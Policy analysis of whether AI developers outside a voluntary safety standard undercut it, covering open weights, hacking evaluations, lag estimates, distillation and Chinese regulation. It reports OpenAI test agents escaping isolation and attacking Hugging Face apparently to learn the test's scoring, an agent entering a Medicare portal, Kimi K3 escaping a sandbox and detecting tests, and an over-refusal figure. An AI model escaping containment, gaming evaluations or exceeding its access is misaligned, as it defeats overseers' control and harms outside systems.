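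The available figures on use are rough. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between August 2024 and August 2025, while American developers accounted for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. These figures are worldwide, so they do not show how much use was outside China. Download counts also do not measure the number of users, because one person may download a model many times and one company may serve millions of customers from a single copy. Meinhardt and colleagues stress that nobody has a full picture, since people can run open models on any suitable machine.

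A court in the signatory's country has more power over this route than over any other, because the seller is local. The American software company Databricks, for example, offers Kimi models as its own service under its own terms. If such a service caused harm in the United States, the victims could sue an American company. But a regulator or customer may not know which model a product contains.

This kind of use is also weak evidence of severe risk, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack is unlikely to look for it in a holiday-rental app. The greater worry is that a hidden flaw in one popular model could end up in thousands of products.

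### Stolen weights

Unlike a public release, the theft of a private model may stay secret. Fewer people then get the model, but nobody knows who has it. Courts can punish a thief who is caught, but they cannot be sure of destroying every copy, so nearly all the protection has to come from the developer's security before the theft.

A regional standard can therefore do a lot to block this route without help from outside developers, though Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that signatories to the American commitments were protecting their model weights.

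### Autonomous systems on foreign networks

An AI agent with internet access can reach a computer in another country as easily as one nearby. The target's defences may stop it, or the developer may, if it notices in time, but a court can usually act only afterwards.

The best-documented incident began with a signatory, OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face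 Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* mentions the Australian government's complaint that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about the incident. Australia has no developer among the Seoul signatories, so it depended entirely on a foreign company being careful.

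These incidents are good evidence that harm crosses borders, but they do little to show that outside developers are its main source. OpenAI is a signatory and had the top score in Wang and colleagues' study. It might have prevented both incidents by isolating its test agents better, whatever developers in China did. Ding and Anderson add that Anthropic reported incidents of its own over the summer.

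Kimi K3, a model from an outside developer, also broke out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Signatories may look worse than outside developers partly because they investigate and disclose more of their own accidents.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Moonshot AI, an outside developer, began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on more than forty benchmarks (standard tests of ability). On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, K3 scored 67.5, compared with 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the card's benchmarks measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

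K3 was not especially cheap either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3's price with that of DeepSeek's R1, which had undercut American models in 2025. This suggests some customers want K3 for its abilities or openness, not only to save money.

Anyone can download K3, but a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. The newsletter Interconnected argues that this changes Moonshot's legal relationship with hosting companies around the world, and therefore the risk that the United States will ban them from offering the model. The restriction gives Moonshot some influence over large hosts but will not deter criminals.

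UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking abilities before the weights came out. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its abilities were well below the frontier:

- In 41 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 on average.
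- In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5.
- K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. They published these findings on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights four days later. Testers can warn people about an outside developer's model, but a voluntary test gives them no power to delay its release.

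DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another outside developer, came out a few months before K3. CAISI (2026) evaluated it in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek reported results level with those of American models about two months old. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

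The evaluation covered capability and cost but not safeguards, so it doesn't show how readily V4 Pro would help an attacker. CAISI had found security shortcomings in earlier DeepSeek models in 2025. By then, DeepSeek had also loosened its licences. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the licence for its V3 model limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but that R1 had the MIT licence, which allows broad use, modification and redistribution.

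### Attacks that used these models

In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several banks in South Korea, home to two of the Seoul signatories, and stole customers' data. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that breaches at seven or more financial institutions exposed the data of at least 68,000 people.

The security company CrowdStrike examined the attacker's files and found that they had mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with ARTEX, a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but it did not identify them.

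The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Of the four AI developers whose products appear in the attack, only DeepSeek is outside the Seoul commitments, so the attack only partly fits what critics of a regional standard fear. Zhipu would also be outside a purely American standard such as the White House Accord.

The security firm Deepwatch describes a similar combination in a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, which it attributes to suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Attackers can still use a signatory's products, and if they can combine several models, they do not need any one developer to have neglected every safeguard.

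The attacks might have succeeded without open weights, since skilled hackers robbed banks long before these models existed. The South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now lets people without special skills hack easily, but the attacker's level of skill is unknown.

Chinese developers have since become more cautious about hacking abilities, after their government proposed banning the export of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced these abilities in its Hy4 model before releasing it and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its latest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. These changes limit what the new models add but do not affect the copies of K3 and V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.

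### The unilateralist's curse

If many developers can publish a dangerous model and each decides alone, the least cautious developer determines whether it becomes available to everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when nobody is reckless or selfish.

Suppose ten well-meaning developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability. Each estimates, with some error, whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. If publication would do more harm than good, most of the ten will probably see this and hold back. But the developer with the most optimistic estimate may publish, making the ability available despite the other nine's restraint. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake rises with the number of developers.

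If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of publishing, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of ten developers independently has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If a commitment prevents seven of them from publishing, the chance that at least one of the other three does is still 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

| Developers that the commitment stops | Developers still free to publish | Chance of at least one release |
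| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 65% |
| 1 | 9 | 61% |
| 7 | 3 | 27% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The first signature lowers the chance by only about 4 percentage points, but the last lowers it by 10. Yet the first signatures to a voluntary commitment usually attract the most attention, and the last holdouts seem unimportant.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the three developers outside the commitment are less careful than the rest, and each has a 20% chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is 49%. If developers share their evidence, their judgements will tend to agree, which lowers the chance of a release. If all ten always reached the same decision, the chance would be 10% even without a commitment. Sharing test results with outside developers might therefore reduce the risk even if they never sign.

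*Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, gives a possible example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and did not publish the weights. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. However, Anthropic sells access to its models, so it would probably have kept the weights private anyway. General benchmarks also do not measure how much a model helps people make weapons, as CFG acknowledges.

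### The case for open weights

The unilateralist's curse applies only if a release does more harm than good, and supporters of open weights think that most releases do more good, partly because they widen access. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that DeepSeek's models attracted users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, not because they were the best. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. A country with no frontier developer can keep using one even if a foreign government or company wants to cut off its access.

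Openness also lets outsiders check a model. Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, noted that K3 came out with government tests of its hacking abilities but no outside audit of whether it would misbehave on its own. Anzen then did such an audit and published all its logs. It found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. An audit like this can warn users about a problem, but it comes too late to stop the release.

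The third argument concerns defence, since the people who protect computer systems need capable models too. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested AI agents on 50 defensive security tasks. In the first stage, which required each agent to find a relevant threat report and explain its choice, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.96, Alibaba's comparatively small Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.90. These scores only partly support the argument, because the stage tests research rather than the ability to stop an attack in progress.

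Closed models' safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Moonshot reports in its model card that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks in its own programming benchmark, which includes some security tasks. Moonshot has an obvious interest in reporting this.

Supporters also argue that only a release's marginal risk should count. Before K3, the best open-weight model for hacking was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with K3's 17. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the Chrome tasks, and K3 scored 32%. Four closed models already on sale had completed the network attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. But UK AISI and CAISI had switched off those models' system-level safeguards for the tests, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3 therefore added to what attackers could do, though by much less than its total abilities suggest.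 The marginal benefits are also smaller, because defenders already had GLM-5.2.

This method compares each model only with its predecessor, so it misses how small increases in capability add up. By the autumn of 2026, Zhipu had released an open-weight model that the US government's standards agency considered the most capable yet at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cited an unnamed American developer's finding that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Zhipu, so the finding needs independent confirmation. But if it is right, a series of releases, each only somewhat more capable than the last, gave everyone abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A developer therefore also needs a threshold that stays the same when a rival releases a new model, like those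 the Seoul signatories promised to set.

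## How much time a lead over outside developers gives

Zhipu, a developer outside the White House Accord, reportedly took five months to match Mythos Preview. Premise 2 is that outside developers have comparable models or soon will. Whether "soon" means three months or two years matters a great deal, because that is how long the signatories have to prepare before the same danger reaches them from elsewhere.

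### How researchers measure lag

To measure a lead, researchers usually score an outside developer's newest model on a set of tests, then find the date when a leading model first scored as high. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. A government preparing for a new danger needs the forward-looking figure, but published estimates usually give the backward-looking one because it doesn't require a forecast.

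The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Comparing K2.6 with earlier models could not show how long Moonshot would take to reach that level.

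The lag of a single model is also very uncertain. Epoch's confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which is newer than K2.6. Averages over several models are more reliable.

Another difficulty is that models improve in jumps. Just after the leader makes a large jump, a follower can be only a few months behind but much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis to compare Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

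### The estimates

Epoch AI has used its index to compare Chinese models with American ones since 2023, and in May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used it to compare open-weight models with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only hacking ability. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a figure from Amodei's November 2026 essay. In the same month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate that allows for new limits on chip rental and distillation.

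| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average (8 ECI points) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
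| Amodei, November 2026 | American and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models after the new limits | Up to 9 months |

Most of these figures fall between four and nine months, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch's two averages cover different periods and different groups of models, since some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Amodei's figure is an upper limit, not an average. None of the estimates is broken down by which commitments developers have signed.

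In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier. In simulated attacks on company networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking even in its day. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, which makes V4 Pro, did not, so it was the only outside developer in the study. It lagged by about five months on the short tasks and more than seven on the network attacks. UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

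It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap had narrowed by July 2026 but may have widened since. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November, scored 47, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

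### Benchmark lag and dangerous abilities

Open models may lag by a different amount in a dangerous ability than in general ability. UK AISI warns that its hacking results provide no information about other abilities, and it did not assume that open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The lag varies even among harmless skills. On a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind rather than four.

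Benchmarks and release dates can both understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can practise for a public test, deliberately or not, but not for one whose questions they have never seen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Its author therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which is a personal estimate.

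Other errors make followers look further behind than they are. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower their scores. UK AISI did not make the special effort that a determined attacker might to get the most out of the open models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can also afford many more attempts. On the short tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed model it matched cost $12.50.

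A general index may also overstate the lag in hacking, because hacking relies heavily on programming, and ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers have come closest to American ones in programming by AI agents. For criminals, the relevant date is when they can use an ability freely. If a leading developer restricts a dangerous model to selected customers, an outside developer may be the first to release a version that most people can use.

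### What a lead can buy

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get models of similar ability without the same safeguards. Whether a few months is enough depends on how long preparation takes. If the lag is *L* months and preparation takes *P* months from the day the leading model appears, people are exposed for *P* − *L* months, or not at all if *P* is smaller than *L*. The following examples use illustrative preparation times and assume a lag of six months.

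| Danger | Time to prepare | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A known flaw in a browser that updates itself | 1 month | None |
| The same kind of flaw in hospital machines that staff must replace | 24 months | 18 months |
| A way to make a new virus, with no vaccine or treatment | Unknown | From the sixth month, with no clear end |

A lead of a few months gives a software company plenty of time to patch a flaw it knows about. Once users install the patch, an attacker gains little from a model that can find the same flaw. But the patch protects only the people who install it, so a hospital with old equipment may still be exposed long after outside developers have caught up.

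Biological dangers may outlast any realistic lead. A report by the think tank IFP on AI that automates AI research notes that current models can design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about laboratory problems. It warns that in some such fields nobody may be able to develop and deploy defences in time. A lead postpones the danger, which has some value if governments use the time to stockpile treatments or improve outbreak detection. But once an outside developer publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities, the danger is permanent unless a defence exists by then.

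Developers can also use a lead to study their own models. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. One such wait fits easily into a six-month lead, but if followers keep moving at full speed, two or three would use up the lead.

### How followers learn from leaders

If the leaders slow down, however, followers may slow down too, because some of their progress comes from the leaders. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. ChinaTalk and mtslive's *America First* both use this argument to suggest that the United States might be able to slow down alone.

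The best-known form of help is distillation, or training on a leader's outputs. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains why this saves so much effort. American developers at the frontier have no better model to learn from, and they rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from those that succeed. They now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques. A follower can train on the successful answers without having to run all the failed attempts. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

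Followers also learn from what leaders publish, or just from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having limited public information. According to ChinaTalk, developers that wait a few months can often buy the same specialised training data for much less.

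### The evidence on distillation

The most detailed early account of distillation by Chinese developers is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. It reported in February that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- MiniMax had over 13 million, mainly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
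- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on subjects such as programming, data analysis and operating a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers for use in training.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it has high confidence in the results, but it competes with all three companies and supports tighter chip controls.

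Even if every attribution is right, these numbers do not measure how much the copying improved the models. DeepSeek's exchanges were about 1% of the total, and less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used in its own small experiment. They can hardly explain most of its progress, though DeepSeek may have had other sources. MiniMax copied far more, and it signed the Seoul commitments, which do not forbid copying a rival.

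The distillation campaigns grew. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, and ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's campaign alone at 151 million exchanges. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation by Chinese companies.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made the same accusation in April 2026, alleging "industrial-scale campaigns", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 scored only 32% on the Chrome hacking tasks, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. One possible reason is that a model cannot learn a skill by distillation if the model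 it copies refuses to demonstrate that skill. If so, the signatories' safeguards would also make their models' most dangerous abilities harder to copy. But this evidence is indirect, and K3 could have done badly for other reasons.

Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Others object to the charge of wrongdoing. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. The American think tank CNAS (2026) gives examples of legitimate uses, such as a developer making a smaller version of its own model. The American companies object to copying without permission, which Toner describes as a breach of contract. American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US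 and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

### What Chinese developers do for themselves

Chinese developers also do original research. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that they lead the world in making models more efficient, and cites DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a change to how a model processes text. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to overtake. If ByteDance can keep up under this ban, followers depend less on the leaders' models than the argument assumes.

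China also has many skilled researchers. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and more and more of them are staying. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it.

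ChinaTalk replies that American developers have far more computing power for experiments and also learn from Chinese discoveries. This is a good reason to expect America to stay ahead while both sides work at full speed. It is less reassuring if American developers halt, because Chinese researchers would keep making discoveries.

### How long leaders could halt

A simple formula shows why dependence matters. Suppose that leaders are *L* months ahead and halt for *D* months. A share *s* of the followers' progress depends on the leaders and stops when they stop. The followers advance by (1 − *s*)*D* months during the halt, so the remaining lead is

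*L* − (1 − *s*)*D*.

With a lead of six months, the formula gives these results:

| Length of halt | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | Followers lead by 6 months | 0 | 6 months |

The formula also works for a slowdown. If leaders work at half speed for a year, they give up six months of progress, so *D* is 6.

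Nobody has measured *s* well. The closest thing to an estimate comes from IFP's work on computing power, as described by ChinaTalk. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months. Followers working alone would then need 13 months to reach the point where the leaders stopped, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.5 in the formula, since a lead of 6.5 months would last for 13.

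Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a similar ratio, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But IFP had little evidence, mainly experiments like DeepSeek's. ChinaTalk thinks the true contribution is somewhat larger, because followers gain from leaders in other ways too.

The formula also overstates how long a lead lasts, because it treats the dependent part of followers' progress as stopping immediately. Followers could keep copying the models that leaders had already released. A pure imitator that is always six months behind, for example, would spend the first six months of a halt catching up with the leaders' last model, and only then run out of things to copy. The lead would fall to zero even though *s* is 1, but the imitator could never overtake. Dependence therefore protects leaders from losing first place better than it protects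 the public from misuse, since an outside model that only matched today's best would still be dangerous.

If leaders keep developing models but delay releasing them, followers cannot distil those models in the meantime. ChinaTalk estimates that if leaders held each model for an extra six months, followers would lose about six months of new material, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow.

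Researchers could get a better value for *s* by training two otherwise identical models, one with a leader's outputs and one without, and comparing the results. They would have to repeat this at several sizes because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the benefit depends on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much computing power it has for training. They could also compare ByteDance's progress with that of rivals that distil, allowing for differences in computing power.

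The companies' new defences offer another test of *s*. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers harvesting 90–99% less data. If *s* is high, Chinese progress should soon slow. But a slowdown would be hard to interpret, because the United States tightened its rules on chip rental around the same time. The fall in harvested data also may not last. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China, some of whom sell their customers' conversations as training data.

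### Chip export controls

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls can lengthen China's lag. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as original work.

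Tighter controls appear to have an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips after Washington tightened the rental rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* describes an Anthropic scenario in which the lead could grow to between 12 and 24 months if the United States closed the remaining loopholes in chip exports and curbed distillation. The scenario is a forecast by a company that would benefit from the policy.

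One argument against the controls is that they have gained surprisingly little time. American developers have 16 times the computing power but are only about half a year ahead. Stricter controls may also bring diminishing returns, because each step up in ability takes several times more computing power than the last. If a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, adds 13 months, then doubling it again to 32-fold would add only about three more. The controls also encourage Chinese companies to find substitutes. DeepSeek is moving from American chips to Huawei's, which could make future controls less effective.

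Chip controls still have an advantage over measures that only stop distillation. On IFP's figures, ending all distillation would raise the lead from 6.5 to 13 months, but it would also reduce *s* from 0.5 to 0, because followers would no longer depend on the leaders. The lead remaining after a six-month halt would be 7 months instead of 3.5, but if the halt continued, followers would catch up after 13 months with or without distillation. Chip controls could extend that limit because they also slow the followers' own research.

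The greatest weakness of export controls, for the signatories' safety, is that they do nothing to make outside developers more careful. They provide time, but the leaders may not use it for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that America is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. That would be enough time to patch a great deal of software, but Sacks treats the lead as a reason to hurry.

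## Rules that already bind developers outside the standard

Developers outside the standard would be less of a worry if rules at home already made them careful. Premise 3 is that no equivalent rule does so, but a missing signature doesn't prove this. Although DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul, for example, it needs official approval before launching a model in China and has signed a set of Chinese safety commitments. It is harder to tell whether such duties guard against the same dangers as the standard.

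### China's launch rules

The main binding rules are China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the key question is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, the process is roughly this:

1. Before launch, the company may have to complete a security assessment and file the service with the authorities.
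2. Regulators can inspect the training data, the way people labelled it, and the algorithms, even though the company did this work before the service existed.
3. After launch, the company has to control content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

The Chinese government can use these rules to hold products back, a power that no voluntary commitment gives a government. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished writing the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

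China also requires most new public-facing models to pass a battery of tests. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that the rules mainly target political and social risks. Officials do not want a model to make deepfakes of political leaders, give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, make users psychologically dependent or set off unrest. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports on a comparison of Chinese and foreign safety tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT found that the methods are similar, but foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests look more at whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values.

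Much of what the Seoul commitments cover therefore falls outside these rules. Chinese law does not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The launch rules do not apply to a model that the developer uses only in-house. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule that applies when a company opens a service to the public would do little to prevent a similar accident in Beijing.

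Publishing weights may also fall outside the rules because, as Zhao points out, it may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company could therefore need approval to run a chatbot in Shanghai but not to post the same model online for anyone in the world to download.

Some newer measures reach further. In April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies told companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). In May, CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters it would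 be the world's first such standard. A draft cybercrime law would require companies to prevent the use of their models to write malicious code.

These drafts do not bind anyone yet, and a mention of AI in a Chinese law does not always create a duty. AI Safety in China noted that the clause on AI that China added when it revised its Cybersecurity Law contained no new legal requirements.

### Export controls on models

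The biggest potential change concerns exports of model weights from China. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which involve AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

The proposed ban would apply to AI with powerful hacking abilities. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists the signs as high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes (isolated test environments) and self-replication. Frontier models without such abilities would need a licence if they met any one of these conditions:

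- at least two trillion parameters
- at least 10²⁶ calculations in training
- a place in the top ten of a Chinese or international leaderboard

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply to a large model only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", meaning information that could endanger national security, the economy or the public if leaked. According to both accounts, the ministries had in mind models like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

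The controls would have wide exceptions. They would not cover technology that is already public, so they could not affect the K3 weights that people have downloaded. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that they would also not cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences. Colville asks whether this would amount to extra paperwork or to real control over open models. The answer largely determines whether the licensing rule would make anyone outside China safer.

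The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). They must register when they license a technology abroad or transfer its ownership there, among other cases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is less clear what counts as exporting a model than as exporting a metal ingot.

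China's motives are probably mixed. The commerce ministry spoke of preventing misuse by non-state actors and keeping AI under human control. But ChinaTalk notes that China has recently used the catalogue to list technologies whose production it dominates, which gives it leverage over other countries. A limit based on a model's size or ranking suits that purpose at least as well as it suits safety. The motive hardly matters to someone in a signatory's country if a dangerous model's weights stay unpublished. The larger limitation is that an export ban would not stop a company from building the model or running it in China.

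### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have also made their own voluntary commitments. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Zhipu, 01.ai and MiniMax signed both these and the Seoul commitments.

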